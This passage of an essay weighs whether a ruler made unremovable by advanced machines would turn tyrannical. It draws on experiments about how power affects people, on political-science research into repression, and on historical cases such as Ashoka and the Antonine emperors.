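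If four out of five rulers are good, which is a generous assumption, and each one's character is independent of the last one's, the chance that the first five are all good is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Voters may choose bad leaders just as often, but they can remove them. Nobody can remove an unconstrained ruler, and a bad one can pick an heir like himself, so bad government would probably last longer than this calculation implies.

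A hereditary monarch at least has a motive to leave his heir a rich country. Millemaci and colleagues cite a study by Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol, who found some evidence of faster economic growth under hereditary rulers where other constraints on the ruler were weak. But this motive doesn't make the heir kind, and the heir of a king with machines might be rich whatever happened to the people.

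Advanced medicine could postpone the problem of succession by keeping a good ruler alive for centuries, but everything would then depend on his staying good, and Glaucon and Herd disagree about whether he would. He could also order his AI to go on governing by his principles after his death. This would prevent a successor like Commodus, but it would also preserve the ruler's mistakes, because he could no longer revise his instructions. Joseph II was alive to change his mind about the coffins when his subjects protested, and Plato's doctor could discard his own instructions when he came home.

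A ruler who cared what happened after him would therefore have a reason to bring back some checks while he still could. Lee, who had wanted few obstacles for his own government, did a little of this. He feared that a future government might squander Singapore's savings, and in 1991, the year after he stepped down as prime minister, the country changed its constitution to let an elected president block spending from past reserves.

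## Experiments on whether power changes people

In Herodotus's *Histories*, Otanes thought that a monarch's power would change even the best man on earth. If he was right, a benevolent dictator isn't safe. Psychologists test whether power changes people by giving randomly chosen people power over others and comparing them with people who got less of it. Because chance decides who leads, if the leaders with more power behave worse, the reason can't be that worse people are more likely to gain power.

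### The theory that power loosens restraint

Most of this research takes its predictions from the approach–inhibition theory, which the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. As Guinote (2017) explains in *How Power Affects People*, the theory builds on earlier work about two systems in the brain. The approach system drives people towards things they want. The inhibition system interrupts what people are doing when they sense a threat and makes them watchful. Powerful people have more rewards and opportunities, while people without power face more threats and punishments. Keltner and his colleagues therefore expected power to activate the approach system, so that powerful people would notice rewards more, feel better, think more automatically and hold back less.

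The theory doesn't imply that power makes people cruel, since someone who holds back less might be quicker to hug a stranger or to hit one. But Keltner and his colleagues expected powerful people to treat others as a means to their own ends more often.

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) pooled research on the theory, covering 1,712 effect sizes from 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants, and concluded that the evidence supports it well. Power was linked more strongly to attention to rewards, good moods and uninhibited behaviour than to reduced fear and caution. Power affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings, and less through their attention or thinking. *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Sabey's university, reports that the studies linked power to helping others and speaking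 up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

In *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, Wei and Jiao (2024) combined 261 effect sizes from 154 studies. Power had a correlation of 0.19 with competitive, dishonest, aggressive or self-serving behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with useful boldness, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge, was 0.21. Its correlation with helping and altruism was −0.07, which is hard to tell from zero. If half the people in a group had power and half the group behaved badly, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 60 per cent of the powerful people behaved badly, compared with about 40 per cent of the others.

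These averages include surveys as well as experiments, and a survey of managers can't show whether power made them aggressive or aggression got them promoted. Wei and Jiao also found that people's behaviour depended much more on how powerful they felt than on their actual position. Feelings accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in bold behaviour that power explained, and rank for 11 per cent. A ruler whom nobody could remove might therefore not act like a powerful person if he still felt weak. Other experimenters have studied how people act when their power is unstable.

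### Leaders who divided real money

The most useful experiments for establishing cause and effect give people real power over someone else and let them profit from abusing it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others have no say. For their first study, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders, each with either one follower or three. The followers were in the same room, but nobody knew who was paired with whom. Every leader could choose any of the first three options below, and leaders in half the conditions could also choose the fourth.

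| Choice | Points for the leader | Points for a single follower | Points for each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Generous | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 130 |

The leaders saw only numbered options, without words like "selfish". Both selfish choices reduced the group's total points, because the followers lost 6 points between them for every 5 that the leader gained. The leaders took home about $16 on average for 15 minutes in the room.

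Bendahan and colleagues measured power by how many people a leader could affect and in how many ways. They estimated that a leader with one follower and three choices had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was 61 per cent with three followers instead of one, 59 per cent with four choices instead of three, and 78 per cent with both.

The second study tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent picked the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower. The researchers randomly chose 72 leaders to get two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. The other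 96 kept one follower and the original options throughout.

Among leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader wouldn't choose selfishly, 47 per cent of those with less power kept to this throughout the second and third stages, compared with only 19 per cent of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly at every opportunity in a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then to 39 per cent as leaders gained power, but stayed at about 14 per cent for leaders whose power didn't change.

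Several weeks earlier, the participants had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty, among other traits. Honest leaders behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't noticeably reduce the effect of gaining power, so they also got worse as their power grew. They may still have ended up behaving better than dishonest leaders with the same power. The effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low levels. The researchers measured testosterone but didn't administer it, so something else about those leaders might explain the difference.

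### Temptation or a change of character

These results fit Acton's saying, and Bendahan and colleagues conclude that he was partly right. But a leader can behave worse without becoming a worse person. Glaucon thought this would be true of anyone who had the ring.

Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a simple formula:

satisfaction = *L* + *lx* − *d* × (*x* − *n*)

Here *L* is the money the leader starts with, *x* is how far he exploits his position, and *l* is what he gains from each step. *n* is how much exploitation people consider acceptable, and *d* is the discomfort he feels for each step beyond it. Up to *n* he feels none, so the last term is zero. He goes beyond *n* only if *l* is greater than *d*. The researchers assume that *d* falls as power rises, because power shields people from social norms and from seeing how their decisions affect others. Power would then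 corrupt the leader in the full sense, since the same wrong would trouble him less than before.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the leaders' consciences stayed the same and only the gain from cheating grew. Suppose a leader would feel as bad about cheating as about losing 100 points, however much she took. She would refuse to cheat for an extra 50 points but agree to do it for an extra 150. This may have happened in the second study, where the larger rise in selfish choices came when the very selfish option appeared.

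Adding followers changed both the leader's power and the harm to each follower. As the table shows, the selfish choice took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Leaders may have felt, correctly, that they were hurting each person less. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to politicians who raid public funds, where each citizen loses very little.

The two explanations imply different things about a ruler who already has everything. If leaders cheat because the prize is large, he should have less reason to cheat, since nothing he could take from his subjects would add much to what he has. If power reduces people's discomfort about hurting others, an unconstrained ruler might feel little discomfort however rich he was.

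Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, tried to observe the change in thinking directly. They used the same choices and payments with students at another European university and analysed the decisions of 149 leaders. The leaders learned how many followers and choices they had, answered questions about three moral dilemmas, and then divided the money. In one dilemma, a doctor has to decide whether to give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The leaders rated and ranked considerations that might matter in each dilemma. Each leader's score was the percentage of weight they gave to justice and the common good, rather than to self-interest, approval or obeying the rules.

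Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower on moral reasoning than leaders with one, when the average was 39. That is about half a standard deviation, a surprisingly large effect for telling someone that they will decide the pay of two more people. The dilemmas had nothing to do with dividing money, so the result is some evidence that power can affect moral thinking in general. But the leaders with three followers didn't behave more selfishly. Having a fourth choice made leaders behave more selfishly but didn't clearly change their moral reasoning.

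| Leader's position | Selfish or very selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish or very selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three choices | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three choices | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four choices | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four choices | 78% | 47% |

Having power over more people made leaders behave worse in the first experiment, but the second didn't reproduce this. In both experiments, people took more when they could take more, as one would expect from temptation alone. Even that result was less certain in the second experiment, because the effect of the fourth choice was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back the leaders from very small sessions, where anonymity was weaker. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

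They also found signs that having more followers led to selfishness indirectly, through less principled reasoning. This finding deserves less weight because their selfishness scale gave the default choice 1 point and the generous choice 2, so leaders who gave money away scored as more selfish than leaders who chose the default. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they count only the two selfish choices.

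The experiment also tested whether leaders would be generous when it cost them little. They could give up 50 cents out of €11 so that each follower received another euro. Of the 149 leaders, 57 did this, 36 left the payments alone and 56 took money from their followers. Nobody could punish them for their choice. These results are compatible with Seth Herd's claim that most people have some goodwill towards strangers, but for more than a third of the leaders, the desire for a few euros outweighed any goodwill they had.

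### Helping, with and without an audience

If power made people generally less considerate, it should also make them less helpful. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. It included only experiments that made people feel powerful or powerless for a short time, then measured how much they helped, donated or cooperated. It found no significant overall effect.

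The average combined very different results for public and private behaviour. In the ten effects where other people could see what participants did, those who felt powerful helped more, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. In the thirteen effects where nobody could see, they helped less, by 0.37 of a standard deviation, but the confidence interval was −0.76 to 0.02, so the true effect could be zero. For the other 83 effects, it was unclear whether anyone could see, and the average was close to zero. People who felt powerful also responded well to appeals that mentioned a benefit to themselves, but not to appeals about the good of others.

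Taken at face value, the contrast suggests that powerful people are kind in order to look good, so an unconstrained ruler, who needs nobody's good opinion, would have less reason to be kind. But the list of studies that Zhu and colleagues published contains errors. A confidence interval should contain its estimate, and for about twenty of the 106 effects it doesn't. One experiment on private behaviour, for example, has an estimate of −0.86 and an interval from 0.40 to 1.32, so either the minus sign or the interval is wrong.

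Five of the thirteen private effects have this problem. Their simple average is −0.41 if the estimates are right, but +0.14 if the intervals are right, which would mean that powerful people helped slightly more when nobody was watching. One reason to trust the estimates is that the experiment with −0.86 comes from a paper whose two other experiments also found negative effects, with matching intervals, so the error is probably in the interval. Even so, the result was borderline to begin with, and more than a third of the figures behind it are in doubt, so it is weak evidence.

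The positive effect of having an audience is better supported, though by less evidence than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues seem to have entered two experiments twice, once from a thesis and once from an article, and these make up four of the ten effects. Each pair has identical group sizes and the same percentage of women. The other six effects are all positive and average 0.62, but they come from only two papers.

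*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* is also evidence against the idea that powerful people help only for show. This 2025 article distinguishes power, or control over things other people want, from status, or their respect. In its first experiments, with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would damage their reputation. In another study, with 150 participants, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt they had more status gave less. Perhaps people who depend on others' respect have to protect it, while people with power can risk being unpopular. An unconstrained ruler would have the least to fear from unpopularity, so he would be free to do unpopular good as well as harm.

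### Whether power corrupts or amplifies

Sabey compares power to caffeine: "It enhances or ignites what would normally be there." On this view, power makes people act more on the desires they already have rather than giving them new ones, so a kind person becomes kinder and a selfish person more selfish.

Researchers can't tell from a rise in average selfishness whether power corrupts people or amplifies their existing character. Suppose an experiment has equal numbers of kind people, who cheat twice in ten chances, and selfish people, who cheat six times. If power corrupted everyone equally, the kind people might cheat four times and the selfish people eight. If it amplified their character, the figures might be one and nine. The average would rise from four in both cases, to six in the first and five in the second. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to measure people's character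 beforehand and test whether power widens the gap between the kind and the selfish.

In 2001 the psychologists Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared how power affects people with a communal outlook, who pay attention to what others need, and people who treat relationships more as an exchange of favours. According to Bendahan and colleagues, power brought out self-interest in people who thought in terms of exchange. Giurge and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that power can make communal people more concerned for others. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues found something similar for moral identity, the extent to which people see being moral as part of who they are. Power made people with a weak moral identity more likely to act in their own interest.

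Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty to work in the same way, but power didn't clearly widen the initial gap between honest and dishonest leaders. An experiment with 168 leaders could easily miss a modest difference, so this doesn't prove that honesty gives no protection. But nearly all of these leaders had said that the selfish choice was wrong, and most of those who gained power still made it. That counts against the idea that power would bring out only good in decent people.

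In a review that suggests how to reconcile the findings, Guinote argues that power makes people pursue whatever goal is uppermost in their minds, and that this goal can come from the situation as well as from their character. A game about dividing money makes nearly everyone think mainly about money. The same honest student might have become more helpful if the researchers had put her in charge of a rescue. If Guinote is right, most people have both generous and selfish desires, and a ruler's conduct would depend partly on what his position kept drawing his attention to.

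If power amplifies the motives people already have, it could still make a tyrant of someone without greed or cruelty. Guinote notes that powerful people usually put the goals of their role, or their personal priorities, ahead of pleasures such as food and sex. Giurge and colleagues mention an experiment in which leaders with conflicting responsibilities tended to favour their organisation over the people under them. Creighton's inquisitors were committed to their work in this way, and more power would have made them pursue it more energetically.

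The two accounts support the motive premise differently. If power corrupts, even a carefully chosen ruler might become a tyrant. If it amplifies the traits people already have, much more depends on the ruler's aims when he takes over and on what sort of people seek power. The evidence partly supports both accounts. Power seems to make the average person somewhat more selfish when there is money to gain, and it affects people differently.

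A 2008 study by Michel Handgraaf and others, described by Giurge and colleagues, is especially relevant to a ruler whose subjects can't resist. It found that more power made people more self-interested, but less so when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people who would bargain hard with an opponent feel responsible for someone who can't resist. The result suggests that losing leverage doesn't always leave people worse off. But Leopold's villagers in the Congo had very little power and got no such consideration, so the effect can't be reliable when the gains are large and the victims are far away.

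### The mock prisons

The most famous experiment on power is now more useful as history than as evidence. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped it after six days, by which time some guards were humiliating prisoners. For decades, textbooks presented it as proof that ordinary people turn cruel when given power over others.

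But Zimbardo also acted as the prison's superintendent and briefed the guards himself. A guard who bullied prisoners may have enjoyed his power, or he may have thought that Zimbardo wanted a harsh prison and that he was helping with the research. The difference matters because an unconstrained ruler takes orders from nobody. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, a 2019 critique by the French researcher Thibault Le Texier, draws on the experiment's archives.

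In 2001 the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up another mock prison, which the BBC filmed for television. They let the guards decide how to run it, which avoids one of the main objections to Zimbardo's version. But unlike a man with Gyges's ring, the guards knew that millions of viewers would judge them. And in any mock prison the guards act as a group and have to agree with one another, so their behaviour shows little about what one person would do alone.

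### From students to rulers

Many less dramatic experiments have the same problem of participants trying to please the researcher. For 66 of the 106 effects that Zhu and colleagues collected, researchers made people feel powerful by methods such as having them recall a time when they had power. See and colleagues did this in their experiment with the jars of coins. Participants who have just written about being in charge may guess what the study is about and act as they think a powerful person would. They are also only remembering power, and nobody depends on them at that moment.

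Several well-known results about priming, the use of small cues to influence behaviour, failed when other laboratories tried to repeat them. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) reports a moderate average effect across many kinds of cue, so it would be wrong to dismiss the method altogether. But an average over reminders of money, God and the American flag doesn't show that any particular result about power is sound. Giurge and colleagues think that guessing also weakens the research on whether people see power as a responsibility or an opportunity, including De Wit and colleagues' study of Chilean and Dutch managers.

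Zhu and colleagues compared people who felt powerful with people who felt powerless, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the powerless group helps more, that may be because feeling weak makes people anxious to please. Finding out whether power would make a ruler worse than he was before requires comparing people who feel powerful with people who feel neither powerful nor powerless.

The money games avoid most of these problems. The leaders actually decided what others earned, they didn't know that other leaders had more or less power, and no follower could punish them. That makes a student in a dictator game a little like an unconstrained ruler. But after the session the student returns to a life with friends, teachers and laws, and probably brings the habits of that life into the laboratory. A ruler who had answered to nobody for thirty years might have lost those habits.

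An experimenter was also in charge throughout. The researchers wrote the list of choices, and a student might reasonably take the presence of a selfish option as permission to use it, even if they would never take a euro from a classmate outside the game. But the researchers also made sure that a leader could do nothing worse than leave someone with a few euros less, so the results don't show how many people would go further if they could.

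Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Someone who casually takes €2.50 from a stranger might be horrified to take his house, but a prize as large as a country might tempt people who would never cheat for small sums. The leaders in these games also always gained by hurting their followers, whereas a ruler with enough machines might gain nothing by it. To learn about such a ruler, researchers would need to give power to people who already had all the money they wanted, and see whether they hurt others for pleasure, ignored them or tried to convert them. Ethics committees would not approve the more informative versions of that experiment.

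## Whether rulers repress less when they feel safe

In money games run by Bendahan and colleagues, the students who led groups couldn't lose their position, but most of those with the most power still took money from their followers. So people can abuse power even when they aren't afraid of losing it. But rulers also jail and kill people, often to stay in power. If fear of losing power accounts for most of that violence, a ruler with nothing to fear would commit much less of it.

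People who blame tyranny on power and people who blame it on the struggle for power make opposite predictions about secure rulers. If Acton was right that power corrupts, a ruler who becomes more secure should treat his subjects no better, and probably worse, because he risks less by abusing them. If Seth Herd is right that secure power improves people, the ruler should repress less once he is safe.

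A fair test would compare rulers who have equal power but differ in how easily they could lose it. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with real governments, because a ruler usually becomes safer by gaining power over the people who might remove him. In a laboratory, psychologists can vary how much power people have and how secure it is separately.

### Leaders who could lose their position

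*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on whether leaders would harm their own group to protect their position. In the basic design, as described in *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016), the researchers put some participants in charge of a group, with the power to direct its work, judge its members and set their pay. They told some of these leaders that their role was fixed, and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. Other participants worked in groups of equals. The experimenter then casually mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task.

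The researchers also asked participants how much they wanted authority (dominance motivation), using statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", and how much they wanted admiration (prestige motivation).

Most leaders did what was best for the group, except those who strongly wanted authority (were high in dominance motivation) and might lose their position. When the group had to build a puzzle, these leaders tended to have the talented member keep time while less able people built it. When one person had to leave, they tended to drop the talented member and keep someone the experimenter had called inept. When they had clues that would help the group, they kept most of the best ones to themselves. Leaders who wanted authority just as much but couldn't lose their position did none of these things. Leaders who wanted admiration put the group first even when their position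 was at risk.

Later experiments by the same researchers found similar behaviour. Insecure leaders who wanted authority sat about 5 inches from a talented subordinate, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals, apparently to monitor them. They also limited the subordinate's messages to the rest of the group and gave a hard maths task to a student of English literature and creative writing. Dictators have treated able generals similarly but far more harshly. In 1937 Stalin had Mikhail Tukhachevsky shot, though he was among the best commanders in the Soviet army.

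Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may be more likely to corrupt people than absolute power, which contradicts Acton. But the experiments show only that people stop defending a position that nobody threatens. A leader whose position was fixed had nothing to gain by wasting the group's best player. Many leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study were just as secure and still took their followers' money. Security therefore seems to remove the abuses people commit to keep power, but not the ones they commit for profit.

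Security may also make leaders reckless. In another experiment that Maner and Case describe, leaders played a game in which they could win more by taking larger risks. Leaders who wanted authority or admiration became cautious when they might lose their position. When their position was secure, leaders of every kind took relatively large risks. A secure ruler might likewise take larger risks with his country's harvest, even if he wished the farmers well.

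### Distrust and punishment

Fear of losing power could lead to repression by making a ruler distrust the people under him. The psychologist Marlon Mooijman tested part of this idea in his dissertation, *On the determinants and consequences of punishment goals* (2016).

In one experiment, Mooijman told 97 Dutch students that they were leading four workers, who would report how many words they had found in a puzzle and could lie to get more pay. Some leaders controlled €17.50 of the workers' pay and others €2.50, and no leader could keep any of it. Leaders who controlled more money averaged 4.36 on a seven-point scale of distrust, and the others averaged 3.85. Leaders who had a stronger desire to keep power also distrusted the workers more.

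The next experiment, with 174 students, used a shared pot of money that group members could take from. Controlling the pot made people more distrustful only if they had said beforehand that having such control mattered to them, and only about three in ten had. In the last experiment, all 62 students had control, but Mooijman told half of them that they might lose it at random. Those who might lose control averaged 4.44 for distrust, compared with 3.72 among those who would keep it. The difference was about half a standard deviation, though it only just reached statistical significance.

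Later work supports the link. *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments and a field study in which people in unstable positions of power worried about losing power and trusted others less. In a study described in Rice Business' *When Power Feels Precarious, Trust Falls Apart*, 206 people imagined being a vice-president of sales. Those who expected the company to move them to another division distrusted their co-workers more, whether or not the company had given a reason for the move. *Macht en leiderschap* (Feenstra, Stoker and Walter, 2022) reports that leaders who think they may lose power also feel more stress and are less willing to share decisions. These effects were stronger among leaders who favoured a society in which some groups dominate others.

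A ruler whose position is secure may not feel secure. In the experiment with 62 students, Mooijman asked them how unstable their position felt. Those who had heard that it might change averaged 5.71 out of 7, but those who had heard that it couldn't change still averaged 5.16, perhaps because they didn't believe the experimenter. A ruler who has survived twenty years of plots may not believe his engineers either, and may keep looking for plotters after his machines have made a plot impossible.

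*Why leaders punish* (2015), by Mooijman and his co-authors, found in nine studies that power made people more distrustful, and that this distrust led them to punish more to deter others. They preferred punishing in public, naming offenders and setting minimum penalties. According to Leiden University's *Power causes distrust* (2016), such punishments don't work very well and may make matters worse. A distrustful ruler could therefore provoke some of the disobedience he expects.

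A ruler who stopped fearing a coup would need to frighten fewer people. But the workers in the word puzzle couldn't overthrow their leaders, who suspected them only of cheating. An unconstrained ruler who wants people to follow his rules could still make public examples of those who break them.

### How governments answer dissent

Experiments with students can't show how much government violence comes from fear. Political scientists have studied this violence as "repression". *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), Christian Davenport's review of the research, uses the term for both violations of personal safety, such as torture, disappearances and mass killing, and restrictions on activities such as strikes and peaceful picketing. It mostly doesn't cover letting people starve or taking their land for its minerals. So even if security made rulers repress less, it might do nothing for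 people whom the ruler merely ignores.

Governments usually respond to threatening dissent with coercion. Researchers have found this so consistently that they call it the "law of coercive responsiveness", and *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* treats it as a truism of the field. The finding fits the view that rulers repress because they are afraid. On that view, a ruler whom no protest could endanger would have no need to repress.

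But the law describes how governments respond to challenges, and it doesn't imply that they leave people alone otherwise. A government may ban parties and arrest organisers so that protests never start. A study that matches crackdowns to protests will miss this repression because no protest took place.

An unconstrained ruler might also face plenty of dissent that poses no danger to him. People could march, make jokes about him or refuse to attend his festivals. *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* points out that much of the research assumes leaders face threats that could remove them from office. If governments repress dissent only because of such threats, the law that they respond to dissent with repression wouldn't apply to this ruler, but it would if they also repress dissent because it insults them or blocks their plans.

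Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, directly examined how leaders' job security affects repression. In Ritter's formal model, a government and a group disagree over some policy or good, dissent and repression affect each other, and leaders repress to stay in office. Ritter modeled the start of repression and its severity separately because the same change can push them in opposite directions. Data on countries from 1990 to 2004 supported this. Leaders with more secure jobs were less likely to repress at all, but when they did, the violations were more severe.

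Whether subjects are better off under a secure leader depends on how much less often he attacks them and how many more people he kills each time. Suppose an insecure ruler attacks six protests out of ten and kills five people each time, causing 30 deaths. A secure ruler who attacks only two of the ten but kills 20 people each time causes 40 deaths. If he kills ten each time, he causes 20 deaths.

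The greater severity might also come partly from which protests secure rulers choose to attack. If a secure ruler sends troops only against large protests, his average crackdown will be bloodier than that of a nervous ruler who attacks every protest, even if he treats no protest more harshly than the nervous ruler would.

In Ritter's model, a ruler has two things to fight for, his office and the policy in dispute. If his office is safe, he still has a reason to fight over the policy. Suppose an unconstrained ruler wants a valley for his data centres and the villagers block the road by sitting in it. They can't threaten him, but they are in his way. He might build somewhere else to avoid hurting them. But he doesn't need to worry that a massacre will turn the country against him, a fear that has restrained many rulers.

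### Dictators who gather power

The most direct evidence against Herd comes from dictatorships in which one person takes power away from the party, the army or a ruling committee. Political scientists call this personalisation. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, measured degrees of personal rule instead of just sorting dictatorships into types, and found that repression increases as a dictator takes more power for himself.

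Acton would have expected this. When a dictator shares power, his colleagues may refuse to approve a massacre, or may remove him if he seems dangerous to them too. As he gets rid of these colleagues, he can act on more of his worst ideas. An unconstrained ruler would have no colleagues who could stop him, so on this explanation he should repress even more.

Fear could also explain the result. Dictators take power from people who want to keep it, often by arresting or killing them. In those cases, repression is part of how dictators establish personal rule, and it could decline once they have won.

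A personal dictator also isn't necessarily safe, even if he controls every appointment. He has no party that might let him retire, and losing power can mean death. Romanian soldiers shot Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife within days of his fall in 1989. Soldiers and officials have overthrown more dictators than crowds have, so a dictator has reason to fear the people he relies on. He may also have few ways of learning what they really think.

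*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler harder to remove, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls. Fearing that loss, he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and nobody who knows better can stop his mistakes. Machines that made his fall impossible would remove the fear that drives this process, but they wouldn't bring back subordinates who could stop him.

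A rise in repression as power becomes more personal fits both explanations. One way to choose between them would be to follow dictators after they had finished gathering power. If repression fell once nobody was left to challenge them, that would support Herd. If it stayed high for decades, that would count against his view, though he could still say that the dictators were still afraid.

### Why the records can't settle it

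Even if researchers measured the effect of fear perfectly, they would still need to know what remains without it. A simple formula separates the two:

repression = *a* + *b* × *r*

Here *r* is the ruler's yearly chance of losing power, *b* is how much repression each point of risk adds, and *a* is the repression he would commit even if he were completely safe. Suppose that rulers with a 30 per cent chance of losing power kill 12 opponents a year on average, and those with a 10 per cent chance kill eight. Each percentage point of risk then adds 0.2 killings, so *b* is 0.2. Extending that straight line to zero risk gives six killings a year, which is *a*. In this example, fear explains half of the killings by the more threatened rulers.

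Herd could be right about *b* even if the motive premise is right about *a*. Studies of job security mostly provide evidence about *b*. No ruler in the data had a risk of zero, so researchers can only estimate *a* by assuming that the line continues in the same direction. Ritter found that security made repression less common but more severe, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A ruler may also look safe because of earlier repression. In 1982 the army of Hafez al-Assad, the president of Syria, killed thousands of people while crushing a revolt in the city of Hama. Syria had no comparable revolt for almost thirty years. The massacre was part of what had made the government secure, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the later years alone that a secure government has little need for massacres.

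AI could produce the same kind of quiet with less bloodshed. If it found critics early and a ruler cut them off from one another, there might be no protests and very few killings. Recorded violent repression would fall, even though people had lost much of their freedom.

### Safety and the four forms of tyranny

Fear can add to all four forms of tyrannical conduct except neglect. Security could reduce exploitation the most. Rulers have taken money from their subjects to pay for soldiers and to buy supporters, and Olson's bandit takes everything when he expects to be gone next year. A safe ruler has none of these reasons to exploit his subjects. But if he wants the land under a village for its own sake, feeling safe won't make him want it less.

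Rulers would probably impose ideals a little less often. Some enforce a creed as a test of loyalty, and a ruler who no longer needed loyalty could drop the test. A sincere believer would keep enforcing the creed, and protests like the ones that made Joseph II back down would no longer pose any risk to such a ruler.

Some cruelty is meant to frighten rivals. Kings once displayed traitors' heads on bridges and city gates, and a ruler without rivals would gain nothing by doing this. But a ruler who enjoys watching people suffer would still want to be cruel once he was secure, and he would no longer have to worry that his cruelty might provoke a revolt.

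Rulers who feel safe could neglect their people more. Roman emperors handed out grain in the capital partly because hungry crowds there were dangerous, and Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine relies on governments' fear of losing elections. A ruler with nothing to fear from crowds or voters would need another reason to feed people, such as caring whether they lived.

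## What people with near-total power over others have done

Although no ruler has ever been free of all danger, some people have had almost unlimited power over particular subjects. A Roman emperor could have a senator killed on mere suspicion, and a planter in Louisiana could do almost anything short of murder to the people he owned.

The famous cases are a poor guide to how often such power leads to tyranny, because people remember them for how they turned out. Suppose 100 nearly all-powerful rulers included ten saints, ten monsters and eighty ordinary people. If historians wrote books about nine of the saints, nine of the monsters and eight of the others, someone who read all the books would conclude that about a third of such rulers were monsters, when the true share was a tenth. A famous case can still show that something is possible, and one in which a ruler treated two groups of subjects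 very differently, as Leopold II did, can help explain why rulers behave as they do. Owners of serfs and slaves are more useful for learning what is common, because they numbered in the hundreds of thousands and most left no reputation.

### Ashoka after the Kalinga war

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 269 to 232 BC. Eight years after his coronation he conquered Kalinga, on the east coast. By his own account, which he had carved on rocks around his empire, the war killed 100,000 people, another 150,000 were deported, and many more died from other causes. He writes that he "feels deep remorse for having conquered the Kalingas" (translation from *Ashoka's Rock Edicts* on Livius, a website about the ancient world).

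Ashoka could have gone on conquering, since the Cholas and Pandyas in the far south were still independent. Instead he sent them medicinal herbs and moral instruction, and asked his descendants not to make new conquests either. At home he had wells dug along the roads, honoured every religious sect and appointed officers to see that prisoners got proper treatment.

His remorse had limits. He kept Kalinga, and his edict doesn't mention sending the deported people home. It also warned the forest peoples inside his empire that "despite his remorse" he could still punish them, so that they would "be ashamed of their wrong and not be killed". *Epigraphia Indica Vol 32* gives the same threat in slightly different words. He also used his power to spread his ideals, though gently compared with other rulers who have wanted to remake their subjects. He banned animal sacrifice, objected to most festivals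 and sent officials around the country every five years to teach people how to behave.

Ashoka still depended on soldiers, taxpayers and officials. His council sometimes disagreed with his orders, and he wanted to be told immediately when it did, at any hour. But after conquering Kalinga he had few rivals to fear, so his case fits Seth Herd's claim that security brings out the better side of people. Many other conquerors have won just as completely without regretting it, so victory alone can't explain his remorse.

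Nearly everything historians know about the Kalinga war comes from Ashoka himself. At the two sites in Kalinga where his edicts survive, two other edicts replace the one about the war, according to History of Odisha's *The 13th Major Rock Edict of Asoka*. He may have thought the survivors needed no reminder, or he may not have wanted them to read that he regretted conquering a country he intended to keep.

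Later Buddhist legends about Ashoka are not neutral either. In them, he murders his brothers on the way to the throne, which makes his conversion more impressive. In one legend, he orders the deaths of 18,000 members of a rival sect, the Ajivikas, after becoming a Buddhist, because someone had drawn an insulting picture. Historians doubt this story, partly because inscriptions from his reign record gifts of caves to the Ajivikas.

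### Three emperors in one office

Antoninus Pius, Marcus Aurelius and Commodus ruled the Roman Empire in turn between AD 138 and 192. Each could order executions, confiscate estates and command nearly thirty legions, but he also needed the army's loyalty, his guards' protection and the help of senators who governed provinces.

The Roman emperor Antoninus Pius used his power sparingly for almost 23 years. His predecessor, Hadrian, had begun and ended his reign with the killing of prominent senators. When the senate condemned a man for plotting against Antoninus, the emperor forbade any search for accomplices. He also ruled that a master who killed his own slave without cause was as guilty as someone who killed another person's slave, and he made owners sell slaves they had treated with intolerable cruelty.

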